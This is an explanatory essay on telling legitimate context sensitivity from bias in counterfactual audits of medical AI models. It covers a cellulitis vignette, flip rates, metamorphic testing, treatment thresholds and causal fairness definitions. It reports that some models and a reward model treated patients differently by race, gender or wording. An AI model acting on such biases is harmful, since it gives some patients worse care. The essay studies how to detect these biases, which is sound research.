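# Telling Legitimate Context Sensitivity from Bias in Counterfactual Audits of AI Models

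## What a counterfactual audit tests and when the right answer should change

In a counterfactual audit, an auditor gives an AI model two versions of a case that differ in one detail and compares the answers. Researchers use such audits mostly to look for discrimination. If a medical model recommends a scan for a patient described as a man but not for an otherwise identical patient described as a woman, something other than the symptoms changed the recommendation. The test is cheap and needs no access to the model's internals. Interpreting the results is harder, because some details about a person do change what is right for that person. A change in the answer is legitimate context sensitivity if the detail justifies it and bias if it does not, but the raw results look the same in both cases.

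A 52-year-old woman has a hot, red, tender patch on her left shin, about eight centimetres across, which appeared two days ago. She has no fever or pus, her pulse and blood pressure are normal, and she has no other illness and no allergies. An auditor could write four versions of this vignette (a short patient case used as test input). The first contains only these facts. In the second, the patient adds that she is terrified and cannot stop thinking about her leg. In the third, she has been sleeping outside since the spring, and in the fourth, she needs an interpreter.

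The plain version is a routine case. She probably has mild cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. *Skin and Soft Tissue Infections* (Chambliss, Rumball and Brown, 2026) recommends five days of penicillin or a first-generation cephalosporin, a related antibiotic. The US infectious disease society's *Practice Guidelines for the Diagnosis and Management of Skin and Soft Tissue Infections* (Stevens, Bisno and colleagues, 2014) also recommends raising the leg, and supports home treatment for patients without signs that the infection has affected the whole body. *Guideline for the Management of Suspected Skin and Soft Tissue Infections* (Mulliken and Doernberg, 2026) advises against blood cultures in such patients and reserves imaging for cases where treatment has failed or a flesh-destroying infection is suspected.

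A model's reply to this case contains at least seven separate outputs, including the disposition, which is the decision on where the patient goes next. A defensible first draft of what may differ from the plain version looks like this:

| Output | Anxious tone | No housing | Needs an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Same | Same leading diagnosis, more alternatives to rule out | Same |
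| Urgency | Same | Same on these findings | Same |
| Tests | Same | Same, with a closer look at the feet and other skin | Same |
| Treatment | Same | Same antibiotic, put in her hand before she leaves | Same |
| Disposition | Home | Possibly a supervised bed | Home |
| Follow-up | Same, or sooner if she wants it | At a place and time she can reach | With an interpreter |
| Wording | Acknowledges the fear | Instructions she can carry out outdoors | In her own language |

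Each "same" in the table is a required invariance, meaning that a given output must not change when a given detail changes. An entry is an expected change if the output should change in a direction the auditor can name beforehand. Each requirement applies to one detail and one output. "Housing must not matter" is too coarse to test because it doesn't specify which output. An auditor who scored whole replies for sameness would wrongly mark a model down for booking the interpreter.

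### How the audit runs

The auditor starts from a base vignette and makes a single change. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which audits how models rank emergency patients by urgency, writes this as x_ij = x_i ⊕ c_j, where x_i is the vignette, c_j is one phrase, such as "Requires interpreter at triage", and ⊕ means adding the phrase to the end. Symptoms, vital signs, examination findings, mental status and expected resource needs stay the same. An auditor can accidentally change one of these while trying to change something else. If the anxious version of the skin case said that the redness was spreading by the hour, it would change a clinical fact along with the tone, and a more urgent answer would be correct.

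The model then answers both versions, and the auditor counts. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the answer differs between the two:

flip rate = (number of cases where the two answers differ) ÷ (number of cases)

The direction of the flips matters as much as their rate. Suppose that 20 of 100 dispositions flip when the vignettes mention homelessness. If ten patients move from home to hospital and ten move the other way, the model may just be erratic, since some flips will appear even when the same text is entered twice. If all 20 move from hospital to home, mentioning homelessness is making the model more likely to send patients home, and the auditor has to explain why.

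Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a large counterfactual audit. They gave six models 150 questions from a medical examination dataset, first without demographic details and then with six opening phrases that combined two sexes with three racial or ethnic labels. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, a flip rate of 20.3%. This rate is hard to interpret as bias, though. The software supplied an age of 45 wherever a question did not open with one, so some models were given a case about a newborn that began by describing a 45-year-old. It also put "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of a question about statistics. Purkayastha and colleagues describe the audit as a stress test, not a clean causal intervention. No clinician checked the cases.

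Comparing accuracy between groups can hide changes in a model's answers, because flips from right to wrong cancel out flips from wrong to right. Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz (2024), in *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models*, swapped gender and ethnicity in published diagnostic puzzles. For one model, GPT-4 Turbo, they found no difference in accuracy between female and gender-neutral versions. This result is equally consistent with the model never changing its answer and with it losing as many correct answers as it gained.

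### Job applications and software testing

Social scientists ran paired tests on people long before anyone ran them on language models. In the best-known study, from 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name common among either white Americans (Emily, Greg) or Black Americans (Lakisha, Jamal). Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks. They also varied the quality of the résumés, which employers ought to notice. Better résumés raised the callback rate by nearly 30% for white-sounding names and by much less for Black-sounding ones.

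The requirement that an applicant's first name not affect the outcome was easy to defend. A first name has no bearing on how well someone does clerical work, and US law forbids hiring by race. The same requirement is harder to defend for most details in a patient's record.

Software testers came to the same design for a different reason. They often have no list of correct outputs to check a program against, so they check relations between outputs, which is called metamorphic testing. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 can still check that sin(π − 1.3) equals sin(1.3) and that sin(−1.3) has the opposite sign. A different paper titled *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied this method to language models with a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make changes that don't affect the correct label and check that the prediction stays the same, while its directional expectation tests make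 changes that should shift the label in a known way. *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models* (2022) classifies fairness testing as metamorphic testing too, and all such tests require the tester to state formally what to expect.

As Racharak (2025) points out in *Test It Before You Trust It*, CheckList examines whether two outputs are related in the right way, not whether either is correct. A model that sends all four versions of the woman home with the wrong drug passes every invariance test on treatment. So does a model that ignores whatever the auditor adds, which is why a careful audit includes a positive control, a change that should alter the answer. An example from Purkayastha and colleagues would work as a positive control. A question asks for the loading dose of heparin, a drug against blood clots, for a 50 kg patient, and the answer is 60 × 50 × 0.5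 = 1,500 units. If the patient weighs 100 kg, the answer must change to 3,000. In another of their cases, a model had to edit a question about a man with bowel disease so that a different answer would be correct, and it changed the patient's sex to female. The answer correctly stayed the same, so the edit failed to produce the expected change, though the same pair would have passed as an invariance test.

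If an edit changes the correct answer without the tester noticing, the tester records a correct response as a fault. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) treats this as a major challenge and uses a second model to filter the edits. The second model estimates the probability that the original text implies the edited one and the probability of the reverse, and the lower of the two is the score. This filter suits paraphrases, but it doesn't help when an edit adds a fact, because the original text does not imply the addition. In the case of the woman who sleeps outside, the plain vignette does not imply that she is homeless.

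Somebody therefore has to judge whether the added fact matters. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used physicians for this. They made broad decisions about whether a patient could manage alone, should see a clinician, or should get a test or referral. The paper repeated its analysis on only those cases where the majority of physicians recommended the same thing before and after the rewrite. In these cases, the physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models still got substantially worse. This is good evidence that much of the models' sensitivity was not a response to a real change in the case. It is weaker evidence about which changes are real, since doctors who overlook a patient's housing will also make the same recommendation before and after. So an auditor needs some account of what makes a medical decision right.

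### The threshold for treating

The standard account comes from two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, who published it in 1975. A doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease and must decide whether to treat, with no further test available. Let p be the probability of disease. There are four possible outcomes, each with a utility, a number for how good it is:

- U₁: treated, has the disease
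- U₂: treated, does not have it
- U₃: untreated, has the disease
- U₄: untreated, does not have it

The expected utility of treating is p·U₁ + (1 − p)·U₂, and that of not treating is p·U₃ + (1 − p)·U₄. Write B = U₁ − U₃ for the benefit of treating a sick patient and H = U₄ − U₂ for the harm of treating a healthy one. Subtracting the second expected utility from the first gives p·B − (1 − p)·H. Treatment is better when this is positive, that is, when

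p > H ÷ (H + B)

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), so it depends only on the ratio of benefit (B) to harm (H). The doctor should treat at any probability above 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm, but wait for 80% if the harm is four times the benefit. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the examples of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable because it kills quickly, and chemotherapy, which they want to be nearly certain about before starting.

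Pauker and Kassirer extended the model to testing in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. A test is worth doing only in between. A National Academies Press volume illustrates this with an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. The result can change what the doctor does only if the treatment threshold lies between those figures.

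A detail can be relevant without changing the right answer. If the woman's probability of cellulitis is 90% and some circumstance lowers the treatment threshold from 10% to 5%, the right answer is "treat" either way. For a patient at 7%, the same circumstance should change the answer from "don't treat" to "treat". Auditors who want to see whether a model responds properly to context therefore need vignettes near a threshold. If the model's answers don't change in clear-cut cases, the auditors have learned little about how it uses context.

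### Four ways context can enter

A detail about a person, such as housing, can be evidence about disease and so change p. Kassee, Dabaja-Younis and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive Group A Streptococcal Disease in Persons Experiencing Postpandemic Homelessness in Canada*, counted severe infections with a common skin and throat bacterium around Toronto in 2022 and 2023. They estimated 371 cases a year per 100,000 homeless adults, against 5.3 per 100,000 housed adults, a ratio of about 70. Among infected patients, 43% of the homeless had broken skin when they arrived, compared with 18% of the others. So a doctor has reason to examine the unhoused woman more closely. The ratio justifies little beyond that, because the yearly risk is still under 0.4%, and the homeless patients in the study died less often than the housed ones (4.4% against 16.7%). Mild cellulitis is still the most likely explanation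 for the problem with her leg.

Context can also change B or H while the disease stays the same. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment harms a severely ill patient more than a mildly ill one. Living conditions can also make withholding treatment more harmful. *Conditions of the Skin and Subcutaneous Tissue*, from the US-based National Health Care for the Homeless Council, mentions that homeless people have trouble keeping wounds clean and may be unable to lie down at night. These conditions make an untreated leg infection more dangerous, which increases the benefit of treating it.

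The formula assumes that the treatment is available, but a patient's circumstances can make it unavailable. *Homelessness*, a teaching module for emergency doctors at UCLA by Janeway, Ogunniyi and Yip, describes a man of 60 with an infected scrape on his leg. The doctor prescribed two antibiotics and sent him home with instructions for wound care. Three days later he returned with a fever, and the infection had spread to his thigh. He had no cash for the pharmacy's co-payment. He was homeless and had nowhere to care for the wound, but nobody had asked about his circumstances. The doctor had recognised the infection and chosen to treat it, but taking antibiotics at home was never a real option. This is a contextual error, a care plan that fits the disease but not the patient's circumstances. A model that gave housed and unhoused patients identical plans would make this error even though its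 flip rate would be zero.

Guidelines already specify some cases where the answer should change. Stevens and colleagues recommend hospital care for cellulitis patients who do not take their treatment as prescribed. But a model that infers from the word "homeless" that someone will not take the pills is guessing about the patient's character. The man in the UCLA case lacked money, and giving him tablets when he left might have kept him out of hospital.

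Finally, the right answer can change with the patient's preferences. Djulbegovic and colleagues consider whether a patient should keep taking rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8% and the relative reduction in clots at 81.2%. A patient who considers a bleed exactly as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot is above 0.048 ÷ 0.812, or 5.9%. If the patient considers a bleed three quarters as bad, which is closer to what most patients report, the threshold drops to 4.4%. At the far end of the reported range, where a clot is 22 times worse, it is 0.3%. Two patients with the same 5% risk can therefore need opposite recommendations. This difference is justified when it reflects what each patient has told the doctor, but not when a model assumes a preference from someone's sex or accent.

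These routes can overlap, so an auditor may count one fact twice. When Djulbegovic and colleagues used new clots both to define the disease and to measure the benefit of preventing it, the formula implied that doctors should withhold rivaroxaban unless the probability of disease was above 83%, which no guideline recommends. An auditor who argues that homelessness makes a spreading infection more likely should enter that in p or B, but not both.

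### Two reasons to require the same answer

An auditor who demands invariance may mean that the detail is irrelevant to the best decision. This is a factual claim that the detail does not change the probability of disease, the benefits and harms, the available options or the patient's wishes, or does not change them enough to cross a threshold. The woman's need for an interpreter has no effect on which bacteria are in her leg, so it should not affect the choice of antibiotic. Evidence can overturn such claims. The Toronto figures, for example, are evidence against the claim that housing never bears on skin infections.

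Or the auditor may mean that the detail is informative but that the model should not use it. Imagine a hospital whose records show that patients who need interpreters miss more follow-up appointments. A model could use that pattern to steer these patients away from treatments that require monitoring, and its predictions might well be accurate. The auditor can still object that the patients miss appointments because the hospital phones them in a language they do not speak, and that the hospital should fix this instead of withholding the treatment. More data on missed appointments would not answer the objection, because it rests on a judgement about which influences are acceptable. Causal definitions of fairness are attempts to make that judgement exact.

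If auditors confuse these reasons and call a detail irrelevant when they mean that using it is unfair, a developer can seem to refute them by pointing to a correlation. If they forbid a detail that helps identify the right treatment, some patients will get worse care, and the auditors need to explain why that harm is justified. One way to avoid this choice is to exclude cases where the detail should matter. Benkirane and colleagues dropped cases about pregnancy and women's health before swapping genders, which removed the most obvious cases where sex should matter. They note that sex and hormones influence many biological measurements, so the remaining cases were not guaranteed to be neutral.

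In medicine, there are few details that an auditor can rule out in every case. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) contrasts diagnosis with fields where a feature can often count as forbidden or irrelevant throughout, and observes that a background cue may be meaningful in one case and overused in another. The paper classes a suspicious pattern as an error only if it still makes no clinical sense after review. Auditors should likewise treat a flip as only a measured change until they can show either that none of the four routes justifies it or that the model took a route it should not have used.

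## Causal definitions of fairness and permitted pathways

To show that a model took a route it should not have used, an auditor needs a way to describe routes. Researchers who study fairness in machine learning use causal graphs, which have a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first may directly affect the second. For the woman with cellulitis who sleeps outside, one arrow might run from housing to wound exposure (how much dirt and damp reaches the broken skin) and another from wound exposure to how soon she needs treatment. Wound exposure is then a mediator, a variable through which one factor affects another. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) point out in *Causal Fairness Analysis* that the strong claims in a graph are its missing arrows, because each one rules out a direct effect, while an arrow that is present only allows for one.

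Each variable in the graph has a structural equation that computes it from its direct causes and unmeasured background factors. An analyst intervenes on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. If the equations are right, the analyst can set housing to "housed" and recompute everything downstream to learn what would have happened to this woman had she had a home.

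### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this machinery into a definition. A model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every possible output y and every alternative value a′,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the protected attribute, such as race or sex. The person's actual value is a, and a′ is some other value.
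- X is everything else on record about the person, and x is what the record contains.
- U is the set of unmeasured background factors.
- Ŷ is the model's output. The hat distinguishes it from Y, the outcome that the model is trying to predict.
- A←a′ means that an intervention sets the attribute to a′.
- The part after the vertical bar is what the analyst already knows. It is the same on both sides because both sides concern the same real person.

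In words, given all that is known about this person, each output would have been just as likely if the attribute had been different. To check this, the analyst estimates the background factors from the person's actual record, sets the attribute to its new value, then recomputes everything the attribute affects and runs the model on the result. Kusner and colleagues reject a weaker version that compares only averages, since a model could satisfy it by treating half the people much worse because of the attribute and the other half much better.

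One of their examples shows why hiding the attribute from a model is not enough, and why a model sometimes needs it as an input to be fair. An insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. People of a certain race like red cars too, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race. Suppose the preference for red is X = αA + βU, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and accidents are Y = γU. A model fitted to X alone changes its prediction when A changes. A model fitted to both X and A predicts (γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU, so the effect of race cancels out.

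### Why the definition is too strict for medicine

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that the attribute doesn't affect, but there may be none. Kusner and colleagues predicted the first-year grades of American law students, and judged that race and sex had affected every available score. They therefore estimated a hidden quantity, the student's knowledge, and predicted from that. The typical prediction error rose modestly, from 0.873 with all the information to 0.929.

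Counterfactual fairness rules out influence through mediators as well as direct influence. If prejudiced employers turn away members of one group, and people without jobs are more likely to default on loans, then group membership affects default through employment. A lender who could foresee every default and refused exactly those applicants would still violate counterfactual fairness, because some of them would have had jobs, and repaid, had they belonged to the other group. Kusner and colleagues intend this result because they want decisions that do not pass on the effects of past discrimination.

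Requiring counterfactual fairness can be harmful in medicine. As *SPARC* (2024) points out, some diseases occur mainly in one sex, so sex legitimately affects the outcome a model predicts. A model that suspects prostate cancer only in men violates counterfactual fairness.

The textbook example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s, when men were 14 percentage points more likely to be admitted than women. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce the gap with two equations. The chance of applying to a science department is 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, and the chance of admission is 0.1 in the humanities and 0.8 in the sciences, regardless of sex. The gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and all of it comes from the choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider the influence of sex through department choice fair, and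 object that counterfactual fairness treats the attribute's entire effect as a problem.

The definition forbids only the net influence. In a hypothetical company described by Plečko and Bareinboim, women perform one unit better than men and pay follows performance, but a biased executive adds one unit to every man's salary. The two effects cancel out, so changing an employee's sex would not change the salary. The company therefore passes, even though the executive discriminates against every woman there.

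Researchers also disagree about how much counterfactual fairness adds to demographic parity, a far simpler definition that requires each group to receive each decision at the same rate. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. Kusner and colleagues had already derived parity in one special case, where the record reveals the relevant background factors exactly and these are independent of the attribute. If Rosenblatt is even roughly right, an auditor who required counterfactual fairness of dispositions would be requiring that housed and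 unhoused patients get supervised beds at the same rate, which few doctors would defend.

### Letting some routes through

Several research groups responded by dividing the routes into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A permitted pathway is a route by which a characteristic may legitimately influence a decision.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label some of the variables that a protected attribute influences as resolving variables or proxies. A resolving variable is one whose dependence on the attribute the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory, such as department choice in Berkeley admissions. A model shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path runs from the attribute to its output without passing through a resolving variable. A proxy is a variable that the attribute influences and that should not affect the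 output, such as a person's name or the language spoken at home. A model is free of proxy discrimination if intervening to change the proxy leaves the distribution of its output unchanged.

The two labels come with opposite defaults. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptical view, every route from the attribute is suspect until somebody names a resolving variable on it, whereas under the benevolent view every route is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. The choice matters most for routes nobody thought of. An auditor who forgets that homelessness makes it harder to store medicines will count a resulting change in the prescription as discrimination under the sceptical view, but accept it under the benevolent one.

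Kilbertus and colleagues also found a new reason not to hide the attribute A from a model. Suppose that A and a resolving variable E both affect a feature X, and that these effects are linear. A model that sees all three can subtract A's objectionable influence on X and keep the legitimate information that E passes on through X. If the model sees only E and X, the obvious way to remove that influence is to ignore X altogether, which also discards the legitimate information.

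Other researchers label whole routes instead of variables. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, start from a ruling by a US federal appeals court in 1996. The court asked whether an employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race, age or sex and everything else had been the same. With W for the mediators, Nabi and Shpitser express this as Ŷ(a, W(a′)), the output when the attribute is a but the mediators have the values they would have had under a′. The combination sounds impossible, but they give a familiar case of it. A nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's lungs. Averaging over people, the effect of moving from a′ to a then splits in two:

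direct effect = E[Ŷ(a, W(a′))] − E[Ŷ(a′)]

indirect effect = E[Ŷ(a)] − E[Ŷ(a, W(a′))]

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. With several mediators, the analyst can isolate the effect along any set of routes in the same way, by giving the attribute its new value along those routes and its old value along the rest. Nabi and Shpitser identify discrimination with the effect along the disallowed routes. They add that the disallowed routes depend on the field. A fitness test that more men than women pass is a reasonable requirement for construction workers but not for accountants, although the causal graph is the same for both jobs.

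Nabi and Shpitser remove the disallowed effect by constraining the model during training. Chiappa and Gillam object that such a model has to ignore each person's own value for every variable affected by the unfair influence, so they correct the value instead. Suppose that unhoused patients miss two more appointments a year than housed ones because the clinic can't reach them, and that an analyst considers this influence unfair. An unhoused patient who missed three appointments would count as having missed one. The model still learns something about her reliability, with the effect of the clinic's failure to contact her removed. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes that path-specific definitions of fairness, which include this one, reduce to counterfactual fairness if the analyst declares every route unfair.

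Plečko and Bareinboim connect the same ideas to discrimination law. American courts distinguish disparate treatment, where a decision-maker uses the protected attribute itself, from disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice hurts one group more than another. An employer can defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing business necessity, meaning that the practice is relevant to the job. In Plečko and Bareinboim's framework, disparate treatment corresponds to the direct effect. Disparate impact corresponds to effects through mediators and to associations that arise because something else, such as local history, is linked to both the attribute and the outcome. The analyst lists the variables covered by business necessity and tests whether each of the remaining effects is zero.

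They try this on 2018 census data on US government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The direct effect of sex was $9,980, and the effect through family status, education and type of work was $5,126. The analyst in their example did not count education and work as business necessities, so both effects were evidence of discrimination. If she had counted them, the $5,126 would have been acceptable, with no change to the data or the arithmetic.

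An effect along a permitted pathway can still be too large. In a later paper, *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) observe that earlier work required the effect along forbidden pathways to be zero but set no requirement for permitted ones. They propose that the effect on the model's output along a permitted pathway should equal the effect on the real outcome along that pathway. For example, a model may treat homelessness as a risk factor for infected wounds, but only to the extent that homelessness actually raises the risk.

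### A worked example

Let A be 1 for a patient who is unhoused and 0 for one who is housed. Suppose that being unhoused raises wound exposure W by 0.5, and that U stands for everything else that affects it. The model gives each patient an urgency score:

W = 0.5A + U

Ŷ = W + 0.3A

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ŷ = 0.8A + U, so the total effect of being unhoused is 0.8. The direct effect is 0.3, which is how much the score rises when A is set to 1 and W is kept at the value it would have for a housed patient. The other 0.5 is the effect through W. If only the route through wound exposure is permitted, the objectionable part is 0.3.

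Counterfactual fairness would require removing the whole 0.8. The score W − 0.5A, which equals U, does this. Suppose a housed patient and an unhoused patient have equally dirty wounds, both with W = 0.7. The counterfactually fair score is 0.7 for the housed patient and 0.2 for the unhoused patient, because it discounts the dirt that homelessness probably caused. She would therefore wait longer for the same injury. A path-specific definition that permits the route through W instead gives both patients the score W, which is 0.7.

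The split into 0.3 and 0.5 is this simple only because the effects add. If the model also gave extra weight to wound exposure in unhoused patients, say through a term 0.4AW, the direct effect would be 0.3 for a clean wound (W = 0) and 0.7 for a wound with W = 1, so the audit result would depend on which wound the auditor wrote into the vignette. Plečko and Bareinboim have a similar problem with their decomposition, which gives different results depending on the direction of the change, and they average the two directions.

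### What swapping a phrase measures

Auditors of language models rarely have equations. The theory closest to their practice is counterfactual invariance, which Victor Veitch and colleagues set out in 2021. It extends counterfactual fairness from protected attributes to any feature of the input that should not affect the prediction. A model is invariant to a feature if its answer would have been the same had that feature been different. According to *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the right training penalty for invariance depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. For example, the text causes the label when a nurse reads a note and assigns an urgency grade, while the label causes the text when a disease produces the symptoms a patient describes.

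Demir and colleagues adapt the idea to open-ended answers. They write the two prompts as x = T(C, a) and x′ = T(C, a′), where C is all the non-demographic content, a and a′ are the two demographic descriptions, and T is the template that joins them. The requirement is

p(H(Y) = h | x) ≈ p(H(Y) = h | x′)

where Y is the model's answer and H(Y) is what matters in it, namely its conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Harmless differences such as pronouns do not count. Demir and colleagues demand invariance only where the demographic detail is irrelevant to the task, so they labelled about 2,500 pairs of prompts, differing in race or gender, according to whether it was. They found that standard reinforcement learning made answers better overall while widening the differences in quality between groups. One cause was the reward model, the program that scores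 answers during training, which gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person. Comparing answers to both prompts under a single prompt removed that distortion, and training on such comparisons reduced the differences between groups while models continued to adapt where the detail mattered.

This formula leaves open what happens when C omits something that a and a′ are evidence about. In the linear example, the same model can produce different audit results depending on whether the vignette states the wound exposure. If both versions state it in the same words, swapping "lives in a flat" for "sleeps outside" changes only A, and the audit finds a difference of 0.3. If neither version mentions it, a model that has learned the link between housing and wound exposure will infer 0.5 more exposure for the unhoused patient, and its output will move by 0.8.

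The table compares this model with three others. It includes a change to the wound itself as well as the two swaps, and it assumes that each model's estimate of a missing W is correct on average.

| What the auditor changes | Score W + 0.3A | Score W | Score W − 0.5A | Score 2W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing phrase, with W stated | +0.3 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Housing phrase, with W left out | +0.8 | +0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
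| W raised by 0.5, housing unchanged | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

An auditor who used only the incomplete vignette would wrongly conclude that the score W is biased, when it uses housing only as evidence about the wound. The same auditor would miss the bias in W − 0.5A, which appears perfectly invariant but ranks an unhoused patient as less urgent than a housed one with the same wound. An auditor who used only the complete vignette would detect that bias but could not tell W from 2W, which overstates the importance of wounds for everyone and therefore the effect of homelessness along the permitted route. A model that ignored wounds would also score zero in the first row. An auditor can detect both the overweighting and the neglect of wounds from the third row, which also serves as a positive control.

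The incomplete vignette is still useful, since real patients' messages leave things out and the auditor may want to know how a model fills in the missing details. But the auditor can interpret a shift of 0.8 only by knowing that the real difference in exposure is 0.5. A model that used the score W and estimated a difference of 1.2 would shift by 1.2. Its error would be a wrong estimate about unhoused people's wounds, with no direct penalty or bonus for housing.

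An auditor cannot, in practice, state every mediator. Sleeping outside affects whether the woman can keep a dressing clean, raise her leg, store her tablets and come back in two days. The auditor can specify each of these, but very few people who have slept outside since the spring have fresh dressings every day, somewhere to lie down and a reliable telephone. Each such fact added to the vignette removes part of what homelessness usually involves.

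A text swap also differs from the counterfactual in the formal definition. If the woman had been housed since the spring, she might never have had the infection. Kusner and colleagues' three steps would recompute her whole record, including the infection, and then the model's output. The swap changes only the description of her housing and keeps the infected leg. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) says of its own audit of clinical AI agents that swapping a descriptor tests invariance to the text string, whereas counterfactual fairness is defined on a causal model. Kusner and colleagues similarly interpret experiments with names on job applications as interventions on how an employer perceives race. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, the swapped phrase is a proxy, and the audit tests for something close to proxy discrimination.

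For most audits of disparate treatment, the more useful test is to swap the attribute and hold the rest of the record fixed. A doctor treating a patient's infected leg, for example, needs an answer about the patient's actual condition. Because the swap holds the record fixed, it is a poor test of whether a model passes on disadvantages already in the record.

When a model acts in several steps, even a complete vignette may not hold everything fixed. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' set-up, an agent ranks the patient's urgency, orders tests, receives the results and then decides on admission and drugs. Each test returns the same result however the patient is described, but if the description changes which tests the agent orders, its later decisions rest on different information. The choice of tests is then a mediator between the description and those decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat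 this as a channel through which bias can spread and do not try to remove it.

### Disputes about the graph

A causal graph shows which pathways exist but not which are acceptable, so someone has to choose the permitted ones on other grounds. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) leaves the choice to ethical standards and the specific context. Plečko and Bareinboim say that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine it, but this offers little guidance where there is no consensus.

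The Berkeley admissions case shows that whether a pathway should be permitted can depend on why it exists. Kusner and colleagues, who also describe a path-specific version of their definition, accept the influence of sex on admission through department choice on the grounds that applicants chose their departments freely. Plečko and Bareinboim include the same effect of sex on department choice in their version of the case, but attribute it to social pressures that steer women away from science. The admissions figures fit both explanations, but the case for permitting the pathway is weaker if those pressures are unjust.

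People can also dispute the arrows in the causal graph. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, data on attributes, features, outcomes and predictions cannot in general show whether a model has unresolved discrimination, because two different graphs can generate the same data. Agreeing on the graph may not be enough either. Plečko and Bareinboim construct two sets of salary equations that share a graph and produce identical data, but changing an employee's sex changes the salary in only one of them. Kusner and colleagues concede that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable, even with experiments on every variable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that the analyst must first decide which imagined worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. Some critics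 deny that anyone can change a person's race on its own, even in thought.

These problems are less severe for an auditor of a language model than for an economist studying salaries. The auditor writes the input and can vary the housing phrase and the wound separately, as in the table, so an ordinary experiment can measure the model's response to each stated fact without structural equations. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the world outside the model. The auditor needs to know whether homelessness increases wound exposure, by how much, and what else it affects. Evidence can help answer each of these questions, though it will not settle every one.

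Defenders of the causal approach reply that people were already making these assumptions and that a graph makes them explicit. Kusner and colleagues treat a causal model as a set of conjectures to revise when new data contradict it. They argue that anyone who relies on average effects while assuring us that no individual is being harmed is making a counterfactual claim without admitting it. Kilbertus and colleagues want researchers to ask what they are prepared to assume about how the data arose, instead of which fairness criterion is right.

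This is a good defence of drawing the graph, though it doesn't show that any particular graph is correct. With a graph, two doctors who disagree about a model that keeps unhoused patients in hospital more often can at least find out what they disagree about. One may doubt that wounds heal worse outdoors, which is an empirical question. The other may accept that they do but object to a second route, from housing to an expectation that the patient will not come back. The auditor has to draw the graph before seeing the results for it to serve this purpose, because afterwards it is too easy to add a mediator to explain away every awkward flip in the model's decisions.

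## Anxious and informal patient messages

It is fair to assume that a medical model should ignore typing errors in a patient's message, because they don't change the patient's disease. The assumption is less safe for fear and uncertainty, because a frightened message may also report a symptom or express a wish.

### Nine ways to rewrite a message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine edited versions of each patient's message. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, wrote four of them: one swapped the patient's gender, one removed all signs of gender, one added uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of", "I suppose"), and one added "colorful" language, meaning exclamations and intensifiers such as "wow" and "really". Simple text rules produced the other five: one turned full stops into exclamation marks, one put everything in capitals, one put everything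 in lower case, one altered or inserted letters at 3% of positions, and one inserted spaces and line breaks at 1.5% of positions.

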